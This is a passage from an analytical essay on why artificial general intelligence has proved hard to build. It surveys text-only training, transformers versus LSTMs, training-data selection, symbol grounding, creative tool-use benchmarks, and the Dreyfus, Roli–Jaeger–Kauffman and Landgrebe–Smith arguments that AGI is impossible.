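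Predicting text requires different skills depending on the passage. To continue "17 × 24 =", a model has to multiply. To predict the second half of a page that gives the same story in English and then in French, it has to translate. If a student on a chemistry forum has made a mistake in the third step of a calculation, the best way to predict the reply is to find the mistake. No narrow skill works on all of these passages, so in Ngo's terms, general systems should lie lower in the loss landscape than narrow ones.

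Language models can predict most tokens from grammar, common phrases and the topic of the passage, without careful reasoning such as finding someone's mistake. Such reasoning helps with only a small share of tokens, so it may reduce a model's overall prediction error only slightly, and training might produce it very late or not at all.

### GPT-3 and the argument it started

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion adjustable numbers. People could give it a task by writing a few examples in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, and it would continue the pattern. It answered trivia questions, corrected grammar and got about 80% of three-digit additions right this way. The adjustable numbers did not change while it did this, so it was picking up the task from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. One GPT-3 network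 handled dozens of tasks, whereas AlphaZero had needed a new network for each game.

The hard paths hypothesis was a central reason why Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had expected general intelligence later than many of his colleagues did. GPT-3 made him think that designing the environment might not be so hard, and Ngo agreed that environment design mattered less than he had thought. Nobody had designed the web as a training environment, yet models trained on its text had a wide range of abilities.

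Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, thought GPT-3's environment was fine but its architecture was wrong. He believed that reasoning requires an algorithm that constructs and tests explanations while it runs, and that no transformer does this, whatever its size. He thought a different architecture trained on the same text would become generally intelligent. Ngo replied that if a transformer could predict text so well without reasoning, the task, like chess, evidently didn't require much reasoning, so a better learner wouldn't need to reason either. He thought progress from training on text alone might level off before models could reason, and suggested that people could mark examples of good reasoning in the text. Shah mostly agreed with Ngo but would not rule out that larger transformers would learn to reason.

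Byrnes's claim about transformers has held up poorly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, don't look very different as algorithms. Yet models of this family now finish programming tasks that take a person a working week. Byrnes could point out that reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, which is closer to constructing an explanation than anything GPT-3 did. But as far as outsiders know, the network that writes those steps is still a transformer.

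Ngo's doubt about text alone looks better supported. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning, which laboratories add after the model has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning changes the model's environment, but it also changes the training algorithm. Ngo's first reaction to GPT-3 also has some merit, because reinforcement learning starts with a model that has already learned a great deal from text that nobody had arranged to teach it.

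### Same text, different learner

Before the transformer, the usual network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and has to fit everything it may need later into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can directly access any earlier token in its window. When a minor character from page one returns on page five, a transformer can retrieve her name from the earlier text, whereas an LSTM must have kept it in memory since page one.

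Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers on web text and compared the compute they needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap grows because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. If the trend continues, the transformer's advantage would be about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and even an early-style transformer would have an advantage of about 352-fold at 2023 levels.

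Later refinements of the transformer made much less difference. Gundlach and colleagues tested several, including new ways of representing word order, and most gave less than a twofold saving. The savings also overlapped. The separate gains over the LSTM multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined improvements gave only a 7.9-fold gain in the same small-scale test.

These results support the moderate conceptual explanation, since a better learner got far more out of the same text. They may also explain why the improvement took so long. The transformer was only about eight times as efficient in small runs, and if the trend holds at even smaller scales, its advantage would have been slight on smaller computers. Somebody could have tried the missing component decades ago and reasonably given up on it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that other valuable ideas may look unimpressive or even harmful today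 for the same reason.

The largest figures are the least certain. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, while the 2023 figure is for about 10<sup>22</sup>. Epoch AI called extrapolation on this scale heroic in comments on what appears to be an earlier version of the study. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

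Loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how many new tasks it can learn. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested in-context learning directly. They used handwritten characters from many alphabets instead of text so they could control the data exactly. Each sequence showed a model eight characters with their labels and then a ninth character to label. The final test used characters the model had never seen, with labels assigned at random, so the model could succeed only by using the examples in the sequence.

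Transformers learned to do this only if their training data contained many rare characters and was bursty, meaning that a character which appears once is likely to appear again soon. Ordinary text has both properties. For example, the word "photosynthesis" is missing from most pages but appears many times on the pages that have it. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters did not learn the skill from the same data. Neither the right learner nor the right data was enough alone, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

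The result may not apply directly to real text. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) suggests that bursty passages may help language models partly because they contain fewer distractions.

### Same learner, different text

The opposite experiment keeps the learner fixed and changes its training text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) made this a competition. Participants start from a pool of web text containing 240 trillion tokens, choose which documents to keep, and train a transformer by a fixed recipe. One of the three main scores is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. In the organisers' own trials, models with 7 billion adjustable numbers scored from 35% to 44% on MMLU, depending on the details of the program that filtered the documents.

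Researchers have kept improving how they select training text. *FLUX* (2026) describes a newer method with which a model with 3 billion adjustable numbers used 34% less compute to match the score of a model trained on Li and colleagues' text.

Patel and Han varied both factors. They took seven published transformer recipes and seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations. At a budget of 10<sup>19</sup> operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute. Adding a fixed bonus for each recipe to a fixed bonus for each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores, so credit can mostly be divided between recipe and text, unlike in the experiment with handwritten characters.

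The difference probably comes from the learners. Every recipe in Patel and Han's grid is a transformer, so their comparison starts after the biggest improvement to the learner. Together with the LSTM results, their figures suggest that the learner improved greatly once, and that for several years afterwards better text contributed more than better recipes did.

More varied text is not always better, though. One of the seven collections, the Pile, deliberately mixes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions. It did much worse than the 2019 collection, which consists of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Patel and Han think this is because their test consists mostly of fairly easy multiple-choice questions in ordinary web English. Part of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from text that resembles the test rather than from an environment that rewards general skill.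 *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of wider benefits in models that handle images as well as text. It reports that better data also improved results on material unlike the training data, with the architecture, training recipe and compute held fixed.

Scale complicates these comparisons. A small model has limited capacity, so its training text must be chosen carefully, whereas a large model may learn more from a huge, messy collection than from a small, clean one. Patel and Han therefore expect that careful selection may matter less for the leading models. They add that much work on training recipes was meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that does not show up in small experiments.

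The second complication is that the training budget leaves out compute spent on preparing the text. If a large model writes or filters the text for a small one, the small one benefits from the large one's training, but its budget doesn't include that compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from a larger language model called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of BERT's training compute, but only because somebody had already trained BERT. Patel and Han did not test text written by models, which laboratories now use widely.

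Current models also fail to learn much of what their training text could teach them. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models look up passages from their own training text while answering questions. On MMLU this helped about as much as five times the training compute would have. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested ways for models to learn more from a fixed 200 million tokens. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped, and so did training a new model on the output of an earlier one of the same size. People learn to reason from a tiny fraction of the text that a large model is trained on, so better learners may be able to learn much more from existing environments.

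### Can text alone give words a meaning?

Even if a model predicts text perfectly, that may not amount to understanding what the words refer to. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and concluded that some symbols must be connected to the world through perception before any can mean anything.

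Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one islander. It copes with small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never encountered a stick or a bear. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. Text contains only the words, so they argue that no learner could get meaning from it.

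The bear example has not held up as a prediction about behaviour. Today's models give sensible advice about bears, perhaps because the web, unlike the islanders' messages, is full of such advice. The argument about meaning is harder to test, because someone who accepts the definition can say that the model produced any successful answer without understanding it. But if text carried nothing about the world beyond the words, a model trained on it should lack any trace of how the world is arranged, which researchers can check.

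In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the relations between colour terms in text-trained models' internal representations partly matched the relations between the colours in human perception. The match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple formula could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's internal activity when it read the place's name, including for places they had not used to fit the formula.

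These models had learned from text some of the ways things in the world are related. For example, orange lies between red and yellow, and the way people write about colours reflects this. A defender of the grounding objection can accept this and reasonably reply that knowing how colours are related is different from experiencing red, but this concedes part of the argument. If a model can learn from text how things are related, it can use those relations in many tasks, even if it lacks experience of the things themselves.

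Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further in 2024, proposing in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that networks converge on the same model of reality even if some train on text and others on images. Jeen summarises their three reasons. As a network has to handle more tasks, fewer internal representations will work for all of them. Larger networks can represent more possible solutions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

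Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from pairs of images and captions. They tested whether language models treat two captions as similar when vision models treat the matching images as similar. Agreement was higher for better language models, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and they left open whether this counts as strong or weak alignment. They also accepted that some of what an image shows cannot be put into words, in which case the two kinds of model cannot converge completely.

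In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued that the way researchers measure convergence can make larger networks score as more similar for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of concepts disappeared, though models still tended to place the same things close together. This weaker result would be enough to explain why a text-trained model places orange next to red, but it does not support the idea that text and images lead to the same complete picture of the world.

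People born blind are a useful comparison for language models because they learn about colour largely from what others say. In 2019 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and texture but not about colour, even though colour was the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words. The blind participants seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was, more than from remembered descriptions.

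A second study in 2021 found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow, but understood colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars. They also made similar judgments about invented objects and gave similar explanations. Blind adults had apparently learned how colour works from language better than they had learned the colours of particular things.

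A blind person can understand a good deal about colour without ever seeing it, which is evidence against the idea that every concept needs its own sense. But blind people have touch and hearing, and they grow up moving around and talking to others, so we can infer little from them about a learner with no senses at all. Lacking senses does seem to matter for movement, since RT-2 learned no new physical skills from web data.

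### Have people already done the hard part?

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that language models succeed because people have already solved most of each problem for them. People supply the training text, the architecture, the training task, the choice of problems, the feedback and the prompt, while the machine only adjusts its parameters. Roitblat calls this dependence anthropogenic debt. In his view, a system cannot be generally intelligent until it can do this work itself.

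Roitblat thinks the debt is largest for problems that lack a clear goal, a list of possible moves and a test for success. Chess has all three, but reducing the harm from climate change has none of them until somebody decides what to aim for. He also singles out insight problems, which people solve by finding a new way to look at them. For example, suppose two diagonally opposite corner squares are cut off a chessboard, and 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, have to cover the remaining 62. A computer could try one arrangement after another, but the colours of the squares show that none will work. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. The same reasoning works for a board of any size.

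A language model can report that solution because people have published it. Roitblat claims that a model could not find the insight for a problem with no known answer. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) similarly called language models "closed-scope" systems, limited to tasks that people have already illustrated on the internet. The range of these tasks is huge, but people had to work out how to do many of them within the last century.

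Roitblat's division of labour is misleading in one respect, because adjusting parameters is how a model learns and doesn't describe what it can do afterwards. One could equally say that a student contributes only changes in the connections between her brain cells, while her school supplies textbooks, exercises and marks. Individual people also inherit most of the concepts they think with. Roitblat's best answer is that humanity as a whole developed those concepts without a teacher, which no AI system has done.

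Roitblat's claim about unsolved problems is too strong. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores the results. It found a previously unpublished way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. But people had chosen the problem and written the test, so this was still the kind of well-structured problem on which he expects machines to do well.

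Research is a better test, because a researcher also has to decide what to investigate. Also in 2025, the company Sakana AI used a system based on language models to generate hypotheses in machine learning, run the experiments and write the papers. The company submitted three of the papers to a conference workshop, and one received scores high enough for acceptance. This was a modest success on an open-ended task, although people chose which papers to submit and the workshop had already set the topic. By contrast, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

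People have also begun to hand some of the work on Roitblat's list to machines. When Li and colleagues chose training text, human judgments of quality were of limited value, and the best filter was a simple program trained on well-chosen examples. Patel and Han report a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI systems could take over much of this work by training small models on different texts and comparing the scores. People would still have to decide what the scores should measure.

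Roitblat believes general intelligence may be achievable but will need inventions nobody has made yet, which is the moderate form of the conceptual explanation. The same weakness could have an environmental cause, because a model that trains on problems somebody else has chosen and framed gets no reward for choosing or framing one. Whatever the cause, nobody can tell from a high score alone how much of the work people did. Roitblat cites a 2024 trial that compared a language model's diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could consult the same model. The researchers spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while the doctors wrote their own in a few minutes. A trial that used the same prompt for both would have measured how much the researchers' refinement helped.

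## The argument that new uses of objects cannot be computed

Roitblat thinks somebody could still invent what AI lacks. Other critics think no program will ever be enough, because part of intelligence cannot be reduced to rules and a computer can only follow rules. This is the strong form of the conceptual explanation. A detailed recent version builds on an older argument by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and starts from the everyday ability to see that an object could be used for something it wasn't made for.

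### Dreyfus on what nobody can put into rules

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired Dreyfus as a consultant on AI. He had been studying Martin Heidegger, who argued that people understand what a hammer is because they grow up in a culture where people use hammers. Dreyfus concluded that a computer, which has no body, childhood or culture, could not become intelligent. Fjelland recounts in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020) that the leaders of RAND's AI project called Dreyfus's report nonsense and did not want it published. RAND eventually released the report, which became the most requested in the institute's history.

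One of Dreyfus's main arguments was about tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars left, and stays upright by riding in a series of slight curves. For a given tilt, the curve should be a quarter as sharp at twice the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this, and knowing it would not help them. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought that expert systems, programs built from rules that experts had dictated, would fail for this reason. An expert who tries to state the rules tends to fall back on a less skilled way of working, so the rules leave out the real expertise.

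Dreyfus also doubted that a computer could tell what is relevant. Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee to the next room. It matters whether the floor is wet, but the colour of the walls doesn't matter unless the paint is fresh. A programmer can add a rule about fresh paint, but then the robot needs another rule for when to think about paint. Philosophers call this the frame problem. (John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes used the name in 1969 for a narrower difficulty, which is how a program that reasons in logic can know what an action leaves unchanged.)

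Both criticisms applied to the programs of the time. Neural networks weakened the first, because they learn from examples and nobody has to state the rules. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo acquired the kind of knowledge that Go experts can describe only vaguely, as when they say a position has good shape. But he thinks such learning works only in tidy, fully described worlds like a Go board. Elsewhere, he argues, computers find correlations and treat them as causes. For example, Google's system for tracking flu through internet searches had probably learned to detect winter as well as flu, and in 2013 its estimate of visits to doctors was twice the official figure.

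Finding a cause requires intervention. In the 1850s the London doctor John Snow suspected that a water pump was spreading cholera, had it closed, and the epidemic ended. Fjelland argues that computers cannot intervene in this way because they are "not in the world", meaning they do not grow up, belong to a culture or act.

Some of Fjelland's evidence is out of date. He chatted with Mitsuku, a program that had won an annual Turing test contest five times. It called one of his questions dumb but could not explain why, as current language models easily can. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character. They took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. Programs can also learn by intervening. DeepMind's AdA discovered the rules of unfamiliar simulated worlds by trying things out. Fjelland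 could answer that those worlds are not the real one, but then his objection is closer to the strong environmental explanation and would not apply to a robot that grew up among people.

### From an engine block to a limit on algorithms

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that AI faces a limit that giving it a body would not remove. They start from abilities that Roitblat considers essential to general intelligence, including common sense, choosing one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent a problem. They think all of these depend on finding new affordances. Their argument has four steps.

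1. A generally intelligent agent must be able to find new affordances, like someone who stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions within a predefined set of categories, which they call its ontology.
4. Therefore no algorithm can do everything that organisms do, and true general intelligence is impossible for any system equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

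Their main example for the second step is an engine block. Manufacturers make it to drive a car, but it can also be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a wine rack, with the bottles in the cylinders. A person can also crack coconuts on one of its corners. Only the weight matters for a paperweight, so knowing that use teaches someone nothing about the corners. Roli and colleagues claim that no list of uses could ever be complete, because the uses depend on goals and situations that keep changing, but they do not claim that the uses are infinite.

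For the third step, they compare a program to a box of LEGO bricks. The bricks fit together in an enormous number of ways, but the way they connect is fixed. If a child also has sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say in advance what the parts are or how they can join. They argue that learning from data does not help, because it also starts with given categories. A person who sees many black ravens may conclude that all ravens are black, but needs the ideas of "raven" and "black" first. Likewise, a program that keeps improving engine blocks as paperweights will never discover that they can also crack open coconuts.

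### Why they think only organisms have goals

An affordance is always an affordance for some purpose. Roli and colleagues argue that only organisms have purposes of their own, because only organisms maintain themselves. A cell's enzymes help make the cell's other parts, including its outer membrane, and those parts keep the enzymes working. If this activity stops, the cell dies, so some things are good for the cell and others are bad. Nothing is good or bad for a program in this sense. Roli and colleagues conclude that a program has no point of view from which to tell what is relevant.

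Their conclusion also covers robots. A robot might have to open a coconut with only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. By moving at random, it may discover that the block is hard and sharp, or that it can be pushed to the left, but it has no way to know that only the first discovery matters. If the solution takes several steps, the early ones may bring no visible progress, so the robot has no score to improve. They think it could succeed only by luck, or because a programmer had already supplied the necessary categories.

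This reasoning seems to overstate the importance of where a goal comes from. When an employer asks a worker to open a coconut, the goal comes from someone else, but the worker can still think of using the engine block. Organisms do not choose their most basic goal either. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, says that nobody told a bacterium to stay alive, and that it can tell food from poison through evolved mechanisms. But natural selection supplied both the goal and those mechanisms, much as engineers supply a program's. Programs may not want anything, but it doesn't follow that they cannot find a way to achieve a goal they are given.

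### Are learned categories predefined?

Roli and colleagues concede that a program could work out the coconut trick from three facts: the engine block has hard, sharp corners; breakable things break when they hit such corners; and coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is a use of an engine block. With enough general facts like them, a program could work out uses that nobody had listed, just as a person who knows English can understand a sentence nobody has said before. The second step of the argument shows at most that uses cannot be listed. To reach the conclusion, Roli and colleagues would also have to show that no manageable set of general properties is enough to work them out.

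This is harder to show for neural networks, because they form many of their own categories. An image network, for example, can learn to detect corners without being given a definition of one. Roli and colleagues answer that a network's categories are still fixed implicitly by its design, its training data and the score that training improves, all of which people choose. They add that surprising results prove little, because a chess program can surprise people merely by searching further ahead than they can.

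The point about surprise is correct, but the rest of the answer applies equally to animals. A crow's genes, senses and past experience determine which categories it can form. If "predefined" covers everything a learner could derive from its starting point and experience, a crow's categories are predefined too. Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's inputs completely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does comes from its own history. This is wrong about trained networks. Two networks can give different answers to the same photograph because different training left them with different adjustable numbers.

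The claim that algorithms only make deductions confuses following fixed rules with making deductions. A computer carries out each step by a fixed rule, but its output can still be a guess. For example, a language model's suggestion to use a wine bottle as a rolling pin may turn out to be bad, whereas the conclusion of a valid deduction from true premises cannot be false.

### Unlisted does not mean uncomputable

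Nobody can write out all the prime numbers, but a short program can check whether any given number is prime. So a program may still be able to find or recognise the things that belong on a list even if the list can never be complete. A defender might reply that uses, unlike prime numbers, have no exact definition, since what is useful depends on purposes that may not exist yet. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a program that recognises every possible use, but no person can do that either. To show that organisms can do something computers cannot, Roli and colleagues need an example of a use that some organism could find but no program could. The coconut example does not meet this requirement, since they have described how a program could find that use.

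They compare their conclusion to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program can list leaves some true statements unprovable. They acknowledge that mathematicians seldom meet such statements in practice and can always extend the axioms to cover a new case, though the process never ends. If the uses that a program misses are equally rare, the limit would be real but would hardly affect whether a machine could learn to work in a café.

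Roli and colleagues allow that algorithms may reach "quite impressive and general abilities" while falling short of true general intelligence. This conclusion is weaker than their title suggests. If general intelligence is a matter of degree, their argument does not rule out a computer having it.

### What if an engineer simulated a crow?

If computers can calculate the relevant physics accurately enough, a simulation of every molecule in a tool-making crow and its aviary should produce a simulated crow that also makes tools. Tiny errors and chance events would soon make it diverge from the real crow, but it should still behave like a crow. Nobody can build such a simulation, and critics who think the brain is too complex to model would say that nobody ever will. But Roli and colleagues claim that algorithms cannot find new uses for objects even in principle, and a simulation that is possible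 only in principle would be enough to contradict that claim.

To reject it, they must hold either that some of the physics in a crow cannot be computed or that physics does not determine what the crow does. Jaeger takes something like the second view. He says that organisms break no physical laws, but these laws do not fully determine how an organism goes on building itself. If he means only that the laws do not specify how a crow's molecules are arranged at the start, the simulation can include that arrangement. If he means that two crows with identical molecules in identical surroundings could behave differently for some reason other than physical chance, that would be a remarkable claim, and he gives no experiment to support it.

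Jaeger accepts that computers can partly imitate self-maintenance, and that self-reproducing patterns have existed in simple simulated worlds for decades. He has two main reasons for thinking a simulated organism would still fall short. The first is a mathematical argument by the biologist Robert Rosen that no formal model can capture everything an organism might do. This argument has the same weakness as the comparison with Gödel, because a model can leave something out and still be generally intelligent.

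The second reason is that organisms do not separate hardware from software as computers do. A cell's genes specify the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes work only after folding into shape inside a living cell. A program does nothing to keep itself in existence, and a user can delete and reload it without changing how it works. Jaeger therefore calls AI "algorithmic mimicry". The difference is real, but it matters more for some purposes than others. Simulating a storm produces no rain, but a simulated calculator still gives real answers. Thinking of a way to open a coconut is more like calculating, because the idea works no matter where it came from.

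Roli and colleagues discuss the possibility that nobody could tell a good enough imitation from true agency, so their argument might not matter in practice. They answer that their account also explains how organisms repair themselves and lets scientists ask questions that would not otherwise arise. These may be good reasons to use the account in biology, but they give no reason to expect the imitation to fail at any task.

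Their argument has better support from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce evolution in computers. In a program called Avida, digital organisms compete and reproduce, and some evolve into parasites. But Roli and colleagues report that such simulations always eventually stop becoming more complex, which they attribute to the software's fixed categories. The moderate environmental explanation would also predict this, because these digital worlds are far simpler than nature and may stop rewarding new abilities.

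### Language models and improvised tools

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested how well AI systems find unusual uses for objects, using 1,683 household and outdoor problems. GPT-4 wrote each problem, then added details that ruled out the obvious solution, then objects that were of no help. People judged 1,306 of the problems solvable, and 1,073 of those called for an unconventional use of an object, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle.

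GPT-4 gave an efficient solution to only 18.9% of the solvable problems, and an unworkable one to 37.5%. For example, it suggested lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks. On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen human answer was right 65.1% of the time, while most of the language models were right between 35% and 42% of the time. But people did better partly because GPT-4 rarely identified problems that had no solution. Over several attempts at each problem, GPT-4 was on average slightly better than people at finding solutions that worked. It did best on subjects many people know little about, such as farming and fishing, while people did best on household tasks.

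*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test with about 14,000 tasks. Each task describes a problem and several objects, part by part, and the model has to choose the right object and the right part of it, such as the sharp tip of a key to open a sealed box. On average, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time, but the right object and part only 19% of the time. On the second measure, GPT-5.2 scored 18% and Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 26%. All ten models are well behind today's leaders. Beyond a certain size, larger models did little better, and scores were lowest when the correct use was rare.

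The low scores probably exaggerate the weakness, because GPT-5.2 also wrote the tasks and the answer key. It started from a use, such as prying with a key, and invented a situation in which that use would be the best solution. GPT-5.2 itself scored 18% on these tasks, which suggests that finding a use for a given problem is much harder, or that many of the tasks have other good answers. When Qian and colleagues compared answers marked wrong with the official ones, a language model acting as judge preferred the official answer over 95% of the time, but it had also received a written justification for that answer.

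A more informative test required the models to ask for each object's description. GPT-5.2 answered after an average of 2.6 turns, and its score fell from 14% to 8% on the sample used for this test. When it got both the object and the part wrong, it had asked for the right object's description only 8% of the time. The test poses a small version of the frame problem, since the model has to decide which objects are worth examining. These failures look more like a lack of exploration than an inability to form new categories, and training that rewards exploration might reduce them.

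Telling a model how to think made little difference. Qian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 MacGyver problems and told it to list the parts of each object, then their physical properties, then what each part could do. Its solutions became slightly more practical but less creative. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports the same kind of comparison, with the same model, judge and number of problems, in which creativity rose slightly. Small differences in these scores therefore mean little, but neither comparison found more than a modest overall benefit.

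### A robot that experiments with tools

The robot in the coconut example had no way to find out which properties mattered. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds out by experiment. Suppose a robot arm can pull a toy puck towards itself with a hockey stick, but the stick is missing. The system has a 3D model of the stick, and GPT-5.2 suggests features that might matter, such as the length of the shaft and the angle of the blade. The system changes one feature at a time in a simulator and tests whether the robot can still do the task. It then looks for a real object with suitable values of the features that made a difference.

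The team tested this on three tasks with real robots: pulling the puck, scooping sweets from a bowl, and stepping onto something to reach a high shelf. The candidate objects included a selfie stick, crowbars, a toy shoe and a laundry basket. The table shows the percentage of suitable objects that each method ranked at the top of its list.

| Task | With simulated experiments | GPT-5.2 looking at a picture |
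|---|---|---|
| Pulling | 90 | 20 |
| Scooping | 40 | 0 |
| Reaching | 67 | 0 |

These experiments are a form of the intervention that Fjelland thought computers could not perform. GPT-5.2 could suggest useful features from general knowledge, but it chose badly until the system tested those features. For example, it tended to choose crowbars that were too heavy for the robot. The whole system also solves part of the coconut problem, since it identified which properties mattered without anyone labelling them in advance.

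People still supplied the goal, the original skill and the simulator. If GPT-5.2's suggestions leave out an important feature, the later stages cannot discover it, and the software could not make about 14% of the suggested changes. Roli and colleagues describe limits of this kind, though engineers could relax these ones by improving the software. The number of objects was also small, and scooping worked less than half the time.

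### Could any machine meet their standard?

None of these systems meets the standard that Roli and colleagues set. They would say that the robot's designers chose its goal and that the language models' categories came from training. In Qian and colleagues' test, every correct answer came from a prepared collection of about 157,000 uses, so even a perfect score would have involved only uses already listed.

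No result could meet this standard, because whenever a machine finds a new use, Roli and colleagues can say that the use was already implicit in its program and training. They do not apply the same test to crows and chimpanzees. They count the animals' successes as real discoveries without showing that the uses were not already implicit in the animals' genes and experience.

A fairer test would give people and robots the same newly made objects, set a goal that none of the objects' makers had in mind, and count how often each group achieved it. The objects would have to be unlike anything people had written about. If robots kept failing where people succeeded, even after training in many worlds that rewarded improvisation, Roli and colleagues would have evidence that robots lack an ability people have, but not that no algorithm could provide it.

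## The argument that the brain is too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, also hold the strong form of the conceptual explanation. They accept that the laws of physics govern everything in a brain. They still think nobody will ever build a machine with even a crow's general intelligence, because mathematics cannot describe such a system well enough. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), set out roughly this argument:

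1. A machine with general intelligence would have to be at least comparable to a person.
2. The only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore artificial general intelligence is impossible.

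On this view, slow progress is to be expected. Programs like AlphaGo succeed because games have fixed rules and a limited set of possible states, and their methods work only on the narrow set of problems that share these features. Faster computers will not help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has already obtained.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with logic systems, such as a clock, whose behaviour engineers can predict from physics and logic. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, summarises the seven features they attribute to complex systems:

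1. Evolutionary character: parts come and go, and new kinds of part can appear, as when a language gains words.
2. Element-dependent interactions: different kinds of part affect one another in different ways. Planets in Newton's physics differ only in mass and motion, but each protein in a cell has its own job.
3. Force overlay: several of the basic forces of physics act at once.
4. Non-ergodicity: averages over the states a system could be in do not predict the course it takes.
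5. Drivenness: energy from outside keeps the system from settling down, as food does for an animal.
6. Context-dependence: the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting, as when a stranger joins a conversation.
7. Chaos: tiny differences at the start can lead to large ones later.

Living things have all seven features, but these do not rule out every useful model, so the argument also depends on how good a model has to be. Landgrebe and Smith require it to be "synoptic" and "adequate". *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) quotes their definitions. A model is synoptic if engineers can use it to build a system or part of one, or to imitate its behaviour. It is adequate if the result meets a given set of requirements. An adequate model can be approximate, as long as its errors do not matter for those requirements. For example, a forecast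 may be adequate for deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow, but no forecast is adequate for deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors in six months.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can at best emulate the mind partially, as a forecast emulates the weather. Whether a partial emulation is enough depends on what general intelligence requires.

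Simon finds two arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work. According to the emulation argument, a machine would have to model the brain. According to the coping argument, it would have to model the open environment that people cope with, which includes the weather, markets and other people. Landgrebe and Smith deny making the coping argument in Simon's form. But they define general intelligence partly as the ability to cope with the problems around us about as well as people do, so they need a reason to think machines cannot cope that well.

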